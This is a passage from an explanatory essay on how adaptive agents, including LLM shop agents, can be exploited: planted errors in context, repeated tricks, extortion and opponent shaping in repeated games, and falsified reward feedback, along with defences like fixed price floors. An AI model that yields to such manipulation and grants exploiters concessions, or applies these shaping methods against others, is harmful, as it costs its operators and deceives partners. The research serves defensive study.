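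If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, it completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, it would have a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first test, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns, so its accuracy per step was falling during the task.

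To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up histories containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Larger models performed much better with a long, correct history, but errors still reduced their accuracy. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a similar effect within a single answer and finds it is stronger in larger models.

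By contrast, versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were equally accurate on turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers found that the models' reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Ignoring the history works well for arithmetic, but it would be a poor policy for an agent running a shop if past conversations showed how a customer had cheated it.

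Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on harder problems in *Contextual Drag*. They showed each model one or two failed solutions, told it to verify them, and asked for a new solution. The results below are for 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 answers to each.

| Model | Correct with no failed solution shown | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
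| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The two strongest models lost a few points and the others lost far more. Telling a model that the solution was wrong and warning against copying it did not remove the effect. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, attempts made after seeing a failed solution resembled its structure more closely than fresh attempts did. When they worked out for themselves that the solution was wrong, the Nemotron models roughly returned to their normal accuracy or exceeded it, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own. So for some models, noticing a failure is not enough to stop them from repeating something like it.

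This matters for exploited agents because their logs fill up with their own concessions. A fresh start removes the influence of those concessions, but also the evidence against the customer. A compromise would be to delete the conversation and keep a short statement of the lesson. Cheng and colleagues tried something similar by having models rewrite or filter the failed solutions first, which recovered part of the lost accuracy.

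In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted a mistaken answer in the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, without telling the model that anything was wrong. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. These losses are much larger than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the table, perhaps because Cheng and colleagues told their models to check the failed solutions. Nam and colleagues also trained small models on conversations that contained planted errors, and these models did 43–60% better in bad contexts than models given the same kind of training without the errors.

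Models also correct some errors unprompted. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in a model's written reasoning on questions it had answered correctly, then made it continue from the altered step. The model explicitly corrected the error in about 27% of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in another 45%. In the remaining 28%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer.

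Agents that act over many steps show similar trouble in less controlled settings. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated records of failed runs on three standard tests and found that agents kept repeating earlier mistakes in roughly 48% of the failures on simulated household tasks, 33% on online shopping and 20% on general research questions. In some runs the agent recognised that it had failed but blamed the wrong cause, and based its next plan on that mistake. The percentages are rough because the researchers had to judge which failures fitted the pattern.

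The basic effect has appeared in several model families and was weakest in the strongest reasoning models. All five commercial models in these experiments now have successors, so the effect may well be smaller today.

### The tenth attempt

None of this evidence directly measures whether an agent recovers from a deliberate, recurring exploit. Project Vend had determined opponents, but its developers kept changing the agent. The reasoning experiments kept the model fixed, but they used tasks such as maths problems, in which no opponent tries again with a more convincing story.

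In a fairly simple direct test, one customer would try the same trick on a shop agent ten times, with the model, tools and instructions held constant. A second copy of the agent would face the same ten attempts, but with its log cleared after each. Comparing how often the trick worked on the tenth attempt would show the effect of keeping the log. The test would also need honest customers, including some who really had been promised a discount, because otherwise an agent that refused everyone would get a perfect score. It should also include a reworded version of the trick, since Anthropic's staff didn't keep using their old ones.

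It isn't clear which copy would do better. The agent might learn from the log to check with the manager, or nine earlier discounts might make a tenth more likely.

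## Can an opponent teach an adaptive agent to lose?

An agent that learned from nine attempts to exploit it could still lose on the tenth if the opponent had planned all ten. The opponent could feign a weakness, wait for the agent to change its strategy to punish that weakness, and then exploit the new strategy. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this the "being taught and exploited" problem in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* and credit it to Sandholm's *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (2007). Sandholm argued that in many competitive settings, researchers should treat learning itself as strategic. A learning rule is a strategy, so an opponent can look for the best reply to it.

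The rock-paper-scissors agent fell into this trap when it saw 20 rounds of paper, switched to scissors and never reconsidered. Continuing to watch the opponent and adjust could help, depending on how the agent adjusts. The theory is clearest for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

### A learner that loses every round

Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors always picks the move that would have beaten its opponent's last move. Against someone who always plays paper, it wins 99 rounds out of 100. But suppose the opponent knows the rule and opens with rock. The agent plays paper in round 2 and loses to scissors. It then plays rock and loses to paper, then plays scissors and loses to rock, and the cycle repeats.

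This agent loses every round after the first, or 99 points in 100 rounds, even though it always correctly identifies the move that would have won the previous round. The fixed agent that plays rock half the time loses at most 25 points on average. An agent that plays each move a third of the time loses nothing on average, although luck will typically shift its score by about eight points in either direction. The opponent doesn't have to give up points to mislead the adaptive agent, because the move that wins one round also leads the agent to choose a losing move in the next.

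Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, show that an opponent can exploit a learner without seeing the score or knowing which moves beat which. They consider games with n moves in which every move beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The opponent knows how the learner chooses its moves. It plays each move once and notes the learner's reply in the next round. Since the learner knows the game and always plays a winning reply, the opponent learns from these replies how to beat every move. It can also use them to predict the learner's next move, so it wins every round from round n + 2 onwards. In rock-paper-scissors, that means at least 96 wins in 100 rounds.

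Blum and Dutz point out that an opponent who always played the same move would reveal nothing about how to beat it. In this unusual setting, an agent could do better by not adapting, because the attacker learns the game from an adaptive agent's replies.

A longer memory delays the attack but does not prevent it. A learner called Follow-the-Leader plays whichever move would have scored best against the opponent's whole history. To learn its response to a move, the attacker has to repeat that move until it outweighs all the earlier ones. It plays the first move once, the second three times and the third nine times. This phase takes 14 rounds in rock-paper-scissors and 29,525 in a game with ten moves. Afterwards the attacker wins nearly every round, with occasional errors while it works out the learner's exact preferences. If the learner looks only at the last few rounds, the attacker has to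 repeat each move only that many times.

All these learners are deterministic, so the same history always produces the same move. An opponent who knows a learner's rule and has seen the history can calculate its next move and, in rock-paper-scissors, play the move that beats it. A more sophisticated deterministic rule would take longer to work out, but an opponent who had worked it out would still win every round. An agent has to randomise to avoid this.

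### What a better learner can guarantee

An agent's regret is how much worse it did than if it had played the single best move, chosen in hindsight, in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does. Its total regret can keep growing, but only more slowly than the number of rounds.

This limits what an opponent can take. Let v be the value of the game to the opponent, T the number of rounds, and R the opponent's total winnings on average. For an opponent who plays as well as possible,

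T · v ≤ R ≤ T · v + the learner's regret.

The left side holds because the opponent can secure v per round by playing perfectly. For the right side, we can treat all the opponent's moves in the match as one mixture. No mixture can earn more than v per round against every reply, so some single move by the learner would have held the opponent to T · v or less. The learner's regret is how much worse it did than its best single move, so the opponent's winnings can exceed T · v by at most that regret. The argument uses only the moves the opponent actually made, so it holds even if the opponent would have reacted to different play by the learner.

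Multiplicative weights is a standard no-regret method. The learner keeps a running total Sᵢ of what each move i would have scored so far, and plays that move with a probability proportional to

exp(η · Sᵢ).

The learning rate η sets how strongly past scores affect the next choice. At η = 0 the agent always plays each of the three actions with probability 1/3, and as η becomes very large it turns into Follow-the-Leader.

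Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, give explicit limits for this method. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the learner has m moves, an opponent who knows everything about the learner can win at most

ln(m)/η + ηT/2

more than the value of the game. With three moves, 10,000 rounds and η = 0.01, that is about 110 + 50 = 160 points. The agent that answers its opponent's last move could lose 9,999. In a match of a million rounds with η = 0.001, the limit rises to about 1,600 points in total but falls from 0.016 to 0.0016 per round.

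### How much an opponent can collect

An upper limit on an opponent's gains may not be achievable. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *On the Exploitability of FTRL Dynamics*, study how much an opponent can actually gain against a broad family of no-regret learners that includes multiplicative weights. Their opponent knows the game and the learner's update rule.

The simplest opponent plays one fixed mixture. If that mixture is a perfect strategy, the opponent's extra winnings are of order N/η, where N is the number of the learner's moves that are not best replies to it. The learner starts out giving those moves some probability and loses points until it learns to avoid them. In rock-paper-scissors N is zero, because every move does equally well against an opponent that plays each move a third of the time. But if the agent also has a fourth move that loses to everything, and uses multiplicative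 weights with η = 0.01, it starts by playing that move a quarter of the time and loses about 29 points before it has practically stopped. Over 90% of this loss comes in the first 300 rounds. The average loss is about 0.03 points a round over 1,000 rounds and 0.003 over 10,000. An agent that learned ten times as slowly would eventually lose ten times as much in this way.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also find that some algorithms in the family stop playing a bad move completely after a finite time, while multiplicative weights only makes the move rarer, so a small loss continues.

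The second opponent alternates between two slight variations on a perfect mixture. The learner has two equally good replies to the perfect mixture, and each variation favours a different one. After each round the learner shifts a little towards the reply that was just favoured, which is the worse reply in the next round. The two variations average out to the perfect mixture, so the opponent loses nothing by alternating, and its extra winnings are of order ηT.

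The cycle of rock, scissors and paper that beat the last-move learner also beats a multiplicative-weights learner. After the opponent plays rock, the learner becomes slightly more likely to play paper, and the opponent plays scissors. With η = 0.01, the opponent gains about 0.01 points every three rounds, or about 33 points in 10,000 rounds. The learner makes the same mistake as the last-move learner, but it loses little each time because its probabilities change only slightly.

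Raising η reduces one kind of loss, which grows with 1/η, and increases the other, which grows with ηT. At T = 10,000 and η = 0.01, both terms are 100. If η is ten times larger, 1/η falls to 10 and ηT rises to 1,000. Setting η near 1/√T balances the two, so a learner should adapt more slowly the longer it expects to play. In a million rounds at η = 0.001, the learner loses 333 points to the cycle, ten times as many as before but a tenth as many per round. A learner that kept η at 0.01 would go on losing 0.0033 points a round for as long as the opponent continued the cycle.

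A deployed agent may not know how long it will play, and a lower η also slows its response to an opponent who has really changed.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove the ηT result for games whose payoffs are drawn at random. It holds with a probability of at least 59% if each side has three moves, and about 99% if each has ten. However, the guaranteed gain is tiny. For multiplicative weights with three moves a side, it is less than a ten-thousandth of a point over 10,000 rounds at η = 0.01. The theorem is good evidence that alternating attacks work in most games and that their gains grow with η and T, but it gives little indication of how large those gains would be in a particular game.

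### Long deceptions and quick ones

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that if this kind of learner adjusted continuously instead of once a round, the opponent's total payoff would depend only on how often it played each move, not on the order. An opponent that feigned a weakness for a long time before striking would therefore earn no more than one that spread the same moves evenly throughout.

With a small η, a long feint can lose the opponent more points than it wins back. Suppose an opponent plays paper for 100 rounds against a rock-paper-scissors learner with η = 0.01. By then the learner is playing scissors about two-thirds of the time, and the opponent has lost about 31 points. The opponent switches to rock and starts winning, but the learner begins to move towards paper. After about 50 rounds, rock no longer gains points, and the opponent has recovered only about 11. The quick cycle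 does better because the learner updates only between rounds, so it is always one step behind.

The trap that caught the agent after 20 rounds of paper worked because the agent switched completely to scissors and stayed there. If the agent changes its behaviour slowly and keeps adjusting, the opponent loses most of the profit from that trap. Cautious beliefs aren't enough to ensure that the agent's behaviour changes slowly.

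An algorithm for Texas Hold'em poker shows the difference. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) describe a program that begins by assuming its opponent plays a nearly perfect strategy. It estimates the probability that the opponent will take action a as

(p · M + c) / (M + n),

where p is the action's probability under the nearly perfect strategy, c is the number of times the opponent has taken it in that situation, n is the number of real observations, and M is a number of imaginary earlier ones. A large M makes the estimate slow to change. The program then plays the best reply to its estimate. Against several opponents, including entries from past computer poker competitions, it won significantly more than a nearly perfect strategy did.

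In rock-paper-scissors, the same recipe could start with 100 imaginary rounds split equally among the three moves. A single real round of paper then moves the estimate for paper only from 33.3% to 34.0%, but the best reply to the new estimate is scissors every time. Multiplicative weights with η = 0.01 would have raised the probability of scissors only from 33.3% to 33.7%. The poker program may change its play less abruptly, because one observation in poker rarely changes the best reply in every situation at once. But Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, acknowledges that a strong or deceptive opponent could turn the method against its user.

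Ganzfried suggests that an agent play the perfect strategy for a while, test whether the opponent's moves could plausibly have come from perfect play too, and try to exploit the opponent only if they could not. This should stop the agent from chasing patterns that are only noise. It protects less against deception, since an opponent who wants to mislead the agent will make the false weakness obvious enough for the test to detect.

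Another precaution is to risk only past winnings. Ganzfried and Sandholm describe a player who is $50 ahead after 50 of 100 rounds and considers a strategy that could lose at most $1 in each remaining round. This player can still lose on average over many matches, because the $50 may have been luck against an opponent who was playing perfectly all along. The player would then be risking money after lucky starts and getting nothing back after unlucky ones. Methods that do cap the loss have to separate luck from what the opponent gave away by mistake.

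### Does it help to keep the rule secret?

The theorems assume an opponent who knows how the learner updates. Few real attackers do, and secrecy can help. Blum and Dutz describe two learners, one that always plays the best reply to the attacker's last move and one that always plays the worst. An attacker who doesn't know the rules of the game may be unable to tell them apart, and a plan that beats one would lose to the other.

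This protection is fairly weak, though. An attacker who knows the rules of rock-paper-scissors can use the three-move cycle without knowing η. The cycle works whenever the learner moves towards what would have won the last round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that their opponent's strategies don't depend on which member of the family the learner uses. An attacker can often guess which way a sensible learner will move, because a learner that didn't move that way would not be learning much.

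This also qualifies the evidence from Go that a changing victim is harder to beat. The attackers that did badly against unfamiliar versions of KataGo had learned to predict a frozen network. An attacker that had learned how its victim changes might still predict it, and could also try to steer the changes.

### The price of randomising

The table compares the average scores of four agents over 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The multiplicative-weights learner uses η = 0.1 because the match is short.

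| Agent | Against an opponent who always plays paper | Against an opponent who knows the agent's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with rock half the time | −25 | −25 |
| Beats the opponent's last move | +99 | −99 |
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights | +89 | No worse than −5 |

In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time earns nothing on average, even against an opponent who plays paper a hundred times in a row. Ganzfried and Sandholm note a similar problem in poker, where raising every hand against someone who always folds would win far more than equilibrium play, which sometimes folds a bad hand. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that uses the history of many hands to adapt to its opponent. The agent made large gains against hand-written opponents and remained competitive against equilibrium strategies. But an equilibrium strategy doesn't set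 traps, so playing well against one is an easier test than playing a deceptive opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, multiplicative weights scores about ten points less than the last-move learner against the naive opponent, but its worst loss is at most five points, compared with 99 for the last-move learner. This is a very good trade if there is any reason to expect a clever opponent. The last-move learner adapts faster, but it is the better choice only when it is nearly certain that no opponent will study it.

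An agent's moves have to be random in order as well as in frequency. Ganzfried gives the example of a player who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order. The player uses each move exactly a third of the time but loses every round to anyone who spots the sequence. People often make a milder version of this mistake. In data from 500 people who each played 50 rounds, Ganzfried's tests found suspicious frequencies for 36 people and a suspicious order for 210, counting each test separately at the 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce about 25 in each group. So an agent that checked only how often it used each move could miss a pattern that let an opponent predict its next move from the last few.

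A no-regret learner also needs to know what its other moves would have earned. In rock-paper-scissors, it can work this out from the opponent's move. A shop agent that grants a discount never finds out whether the customer would have paid full price. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend part of their analysis to learners that see only the result of the move they made, and find that opponents can still exploit them at some learning rates. Such learners have to try each option to learn what it earns, which generally increases both their regret and the amount an opponent can take.

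The bound has a more basic limitation for a shop. It limits what the opponent wins, which protects the agent only if every point the opponent wins is a point the agent loses. But a fair sale leaves both the shop and the customer better off, and the customer can threaten to walk away.

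## Can an agent that adapts be pressured into unfair terms?

Suppose a snack costs a shop agent $2 and is worth $6 to a customer. Any price in between benefits both sides, which have $4 to divide. The customer refuses to pay more than $2.50. A shop that moves its price towards whatever has earned most will end up charging $2.50, because every higher price earned nothing. It makes 50 cents on each sale, and the customer keeps $3.50. A customer who knew that the shop would never go below $4 would have done best to pay $4.

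The adaptive shop made no obvious mistake. $2.50 is the shop's best price against a customer who behaves like this, so its regret is low. In a zero-sum game, low regret also limits what an opponent can win. Here it only shows that the shop responded well to terms the customer was free to choose.

### How extortion works

The standard model of this problem is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but over many rounds each player can reward or punish the other.

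*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can force an unequal division of the gains. This player, the extorter, bases each move only on the previous round. An extortion factor sets how much larger the extorter's share will be than the other player's. The table shows the strategy for a factor of 3.

| Previous round | Extorter's points | Opponent's points | (Extorter's − 1) − 3 × (opponent's − 1) | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
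|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column explains where the probabilities come from. Count the extorter's last move as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. Its chance of cooperating next differs from that number by exactly 1/26 of the figure in the fourth column. After mutual cooperation, for instance, it drops from 1 to 11/13, which is a fall of 4/26. Over a long match, the extorter's average chance of cooperating must equal how often it actually cooperates, so these differences average out to zero. The fourth column must then average zero as well, whatever the opponent does. In other words,

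extorter's average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1).

The opponent can move both scores along this line but not off it. If it never cooperates, both players get 1 point a round. If it cooperates at random half the time, it gets 1.52 and the extorter 2.56. If it always cooperates, it gets about 1.91 and the extorter about 3.73, because the extorter still defects in four rounds out of 11. The opponent's score rises as it cooperates more, so a learner that maximizes only its own score ends up always cooperating.

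Press and Dyson simulated a learner of this kind, which adjusted its strategy in small steps against an extorter with a factor of 5. In every run the learner ended up with about 1.59 points a round and the extorter with 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens, but they did prove that the extorter's opponent gains nothing from a longer memory or from changing its strategy quickly.

The extorter can't demand everything. As the factor grows, the most the opponent can earn falls towards 1, which it could get by defecting anyway, so it has less reason to cooperate.

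### Refusing in advance

An opponent who understands what is happening can refuse to cooperate. If it always defects against an extortion factor of 3, it scores 0.91 points a round less than it would by giving in, and the extorter scores 2.73 less. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if the extorter is watching and might lower its demand. If the extorter has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, the opponent only loses points by refusing.

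The outcome therefore depends heavily on which player's strategy is fixed. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reversed the usual set-up by fixing the strategy of the player under pressure and letting the extorter adjust. They found classes of "unbending" strategies against which an extorter earns the most by offering equal shares.

Here is one such strategy. The player always cooperates after mutual cooperation, 30% of the time after only the opponent defected, 80% of the time after only the player itself defected, and 20% of the time after both defected. By the same averaging argument,

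3 − player's average = 2 × (3 − opponent's average).

No opponent can average more than 3 points a round against this player. If one did, the player would average more than 3 too, and the two can never share more than 6 points in a round. An extorter earns less the more it demands. One with a factor of 3 gets 2.2 points a round and one with a factor of 1.5 gets 2.5, while an opponent that accepts equal shares gets 3.

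The commitment lowers the unbending player's score if the extorter never adjusts. Against a factor of 3, the player gets 1.4 points a round, when it could have had 1.91 by giving in. Two fixed extorters playing each other do even worse, with 1 point each. Refusing helps only if the other side can still change its behaviour and can learn that pressure doesn't work.

A fixed policy has an advantage here that it lacked in Go, because anyone who tests it repeatedly will find that it doesn't give way. An adaptive agent can refuse too, but a customer who has seen it give in on the twentieth request will ask twenty times. The fixed policy also has to be a good one, because an agent that always cooperated would earn nothing against an opponent that always defected.

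People often refuse extortion even when refusing costs them money, as Chen and Fu note. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that, in laboratory games, extortion paid better than a generous strategy when the match was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extorting programs eventually earned more on average than mutual cooperation would have paid. Perhaps people saw little point in punishing a program that would not stop extorting them.

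### Extorting an agent that adapts in context

Press and Dyson's learner changes its strategy a little at a time. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent that adapts only through its context has the same weakness. The agents were small neural networks that read the history of the current episode, which was 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the other player scored −1.

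The agent first trained against partners with randomly chosen strategies. Each partner had one probability of cooperating in the opening round and another for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent learned to infer a partner's strategy from its moves, and settled on the best reply within the episode.

The researchers then froze this agent's weights, so that it could adapt only in context, and trained a new agent solely against it. The new agent learned to extort the adapter by rewarding its shifts towards cooperation. This drew the adapter into cooperating on unfair terms, and the new agent took the larger share. The new agent earned about 1.25 points a round when trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, and about 0.9 with the researchers' own method, in which agents choose moves by simulating the next 15 rounds.

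Only the agent that earned 1.25 did better than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, a factor of 3 against full cooperation would give 1.29 and 0.43. Weis and colleagues note that the agent with 1.25 played irregularly and may have found a more complicated way to exploit its particular opponent.

Next, two extorters played each other while both continued to learn. Each still adapted within the episode, so each pushed the other into cooperating a little more, and the weight updates then reinforced the change. With the simulation-based method, the pairs moved towards cooperation. With the standard method they did too at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

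In the full experiment, the agents trained under all these pressures at once. They played half their episodes against another learning agent and half against random partners, and had to infer which kind they were facing. They reached cooperation with both training methods. The researchers then tried two changes:

- They told each agent at the start of the episode what kind of partner it had, so that it didn't need to infer this from the moves.
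- They removed the random partners, so that the agents had little reason to learn to adapt.

Either change led to mutual defection, with a payoff of 0 per round, compared with 1 for cooperation. Adapting made these agents easy to extort, but it also kept them out of the worst outcome.

A deployed agent that adapts may be pressured into unfair terms without gaining the benefit of cooperation, which emerged when both sides could keep updating their weights. A language model that adapts in context with frozen weights is like the frozen adapter, and anyone who can train against a copy of it is like the new agent. The model can still yield under pressure even though its weights are frozen.

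Even so, an extorted agent may be better off than it would be with a less skilled partner. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested a game in which two players pick apples, and the apples grow faster if someone cleans a nearby river. Agents trained to influence learning partners got those partners to do more of the cleaning. The partners still earned more than with agents trained by older methods, because the river was cleaner and the players spent less time attacking each other.

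### Shaping a language model by playing against it

Opponent shaping means choosing actions to influence what the other player learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how agents trained to do this, without a built-in model of their opponent, rediscovered Press and Dyson's extortion strategies on their own.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested opponent shaping with language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small model with about two billion weights, and they communicated only through their moves. They played five consecutive games of 20 rounds each. The opponent updated its weights after every game to increase its own score. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after all five games, so its training rewarded moves that raised its score once the opponent had changed. The table gives average points per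 round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (4, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies (zero-sum) | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper scored almost the maximum of 4. Its opponent averaged 0.10, although always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1. This is worse than extortion, because a fixed extorter has to make cooperating score better than refusing, while a shaper that keeps changing its behaviour can reward cooperation until the opponent has learned to cooperate, and then stop. The training curves show this happening, with the shaper cooperating at a steady rate for a while and then gradually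 less.

In the last two games, being shaped helped the opponent. In a stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing. Ordinary learners usually settled for hunting hares, while the shaper led its opponent to the better outcome every time. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper received 6 points for mutual cooperation, and its opponent's payoffs stayed the same. The opponent's average rose from 1.00 to 2.86. How well an agent that can be shaped does therefore depends heavily on its partner's goals.

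*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent's ability to exploit a learner can depend on changing its own behaviour over time. The agent, DUOS, played 50 matches of 20 rounds against a simple learner, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. At those rates the learner can have earned at most about 0.63 points a round, again less than it would have got by defecting. When DUOS used its final policy in every match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, because DUOS had needed the earlier matches to teach it to cooperate. DUOS cooperated almost all the time when paired with a copy of itself.

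In both experiments, the victims learned between matches by changing their weights or strategy parameters, so the results are stronger evidence about agents that train on their own interactions than about agents that adapt in context. The Gemma 2 model was also small and answered with a single token per move, so that experiment didn't test persuasion, threats or promises.

Larger models can resist some pressure, depending on their training. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models played the prisoner's dilemma in a tournament against 240 well-known strategies. The models did as well as the best of these strategies, and sometimes better. They also adapted quickly when an opponent changed strategy mid-game, but nobody had trained the 240 strategies to beat a language model.

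Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that agents which had become greedy through ordinary reinforcement learning could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, because it cooperated too readily when set to think only briefly. The researchers then trained other language models with a method called Advantage Alignment, which strengthens actions that help the partner when the agent has recently been doing well and weakens them when it has been doing badly. They then stopped training the resulting agent and trained a greedy learner against it. The learner failed to exploit the agent and moved towards cooperation. This is Chen and Fu's defence applied to a language model. The agent still responds to each move, but the way it responds stays fixed, so the other side has to adjust.

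### A seller who starts by giving things away

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated sale, which is closer to commerce than the prisoner's dilemma is. The buyer learns by a standard no-regret method. The methods covered, which include multiplicative weights, almost always choose an option whose total payoff so far is close to the best.

In an example with 1,200 rounds, a seller offers a buyer one item per round. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in a quarter, at random. The items are worth $600 to the buyer in total, and the most the seller can earn with a constant price is $300.

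Suppose instead that the seller gives the item away to anyone who takes part in the first 600 rounds and charges $1 in the rest. The buyer has to decide whether to take part before learning the price, and keeps a separate running total for each value of the item. When the item is worth 50 cents, the buyer gains 50 cents each time in the first half and loses 50 cents each time in the second. That running total reaches zero only at the end, so the buyer keeps taking part. When the item is worth 25 cents, the buyer gains 25 cents each time in the first half but loses 75 cents each time in the second, and stops at round 800. The seller earns $200 between rounds 601 and 800 and another $200 after that, for a total of $400.

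The seller can get close to the full $600 in a long enough sale by offering a wider choice of bids, each with its own free period and its own expensive period. The buyer is left with almost nothing but still has low regret, because no single bid would have done much better over the entire sale. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several competing buyers.

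Braverman and colleagues also show how the buyer can limit the damage. One remedy is a learning rule that also compares the buyer's results with what it would have gained by acting as if the item were worth less. In the example, a buyer using this rule would learn that it does better by treating a 50-cent item like a 25-cent one and stopping at round 800. The seller could then earn almost no more than by charging a constant price. A simpler remedy is for the buyer to keep learning but never bid more than the item is worth, which reduces the most that the seller can earn in this example to about $350.

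### From small games to deployed agents

The rule against overbidding would be easy to give a deployed agent. A shop agent could learn what to stock and how to describe it while its lowest acceptable price stayed fixed, or changed only with a manager's approval. Customers could still influence the agent, but no series of refusals or early favours would get it to sell below that price.

Choosing the floor is harder than in these games, where everyone's payoffs are known or the buyer at least knows what the item is worth. The shop agent described at the start can't tell a customer who is bluffing from one who can't afford more than $2.50. With a $4 floor, the agent gets a better price from the customer who is bluffing but loses a profitable sale to the one who isn't. A floor that just covers the $2 cost prevents losses, but customers can still pressure the agent into giving up almost all of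 the $4 at stake.

The two players in these games also can't switch partners. A shop with hundreds of customers loses only one sale by refusing a customer, so extortion should be much less of a threat there than in a negotiation with a supplier the shop can't replace. But customers can share what worked, and a person who has failed once can come back under another name. The agent may then in effect face one persistent opponent while treating each conversation as new.

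It is also unclear how easily a large language model that adapts only in context would give in to a partner trained to extort it. Weis and colleagues' adapter was a small network that had learned to find the best reply to whatever partner it met, and an extorter relies on its partner doing this. In Akata and colleagues' games, GPT-4 refused to cooperate again after one betrayal, which would have protected it from extortion but also made it lose a willing partner.

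## How much false feedback does it take to mislead an agent that learns in context?

In the repeated games so far, the agent's record was accurate. An attacker who can falsify the record can mislead the agent more easily. Suppose a shop agent tries five suppliers and gradually settles on the one that brings in the most profit. A rival who can alter some of the profit figures could make the agent settle on the worst supplier without selling it anything. The number of figures the rival must alter depends largely on whether the rival can choose which ones, and on what the agent's training has prepared it for.

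### A network that works as a learning algorithm

Researchers usually study this kind of choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. The agent has several options, called arms. Each arm gives random rewards with its own fixed average, and the agent sees only the reward of the arm it picks.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to solve such problems without changing its weights in use. They called it the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Its training on bandits works as follows:

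1. The researchers generate a random problem with five arms. Each arm's average is a random number between 0 and 1, and single rewards vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3.
2. They generate a record of up to 500 picks and rewards from that problem, with a different mix of arms in each record.
3. They train the network to name the best arm from the record. They know the answer because they made the problem.

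In the third step, the training minimises

−Σ log M(a* | Dⱼ),

where a* is the best arm, Dⱼ is the first j entries of the record, and M is the probability the network gives to that arm. Li and colleagues' card-playing transformer learned by imitating other learners as they improved. This one only ever practises giving the right answer.

The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities are accurate. If arm 3 is best in 70% of the problems that could have produced a given record, the network should give arm 3 a probability of 70%. In use, the network starts with an empty record, picks an arm at random according to its probabilities, adds the reward to the record and repeats. At first it has no reason to prefer any arm, so it tries them all. As the record grows, the network concentrates on the best arm. It explores about as well as algorithms designed to explore, although nobody trained it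 to do so.

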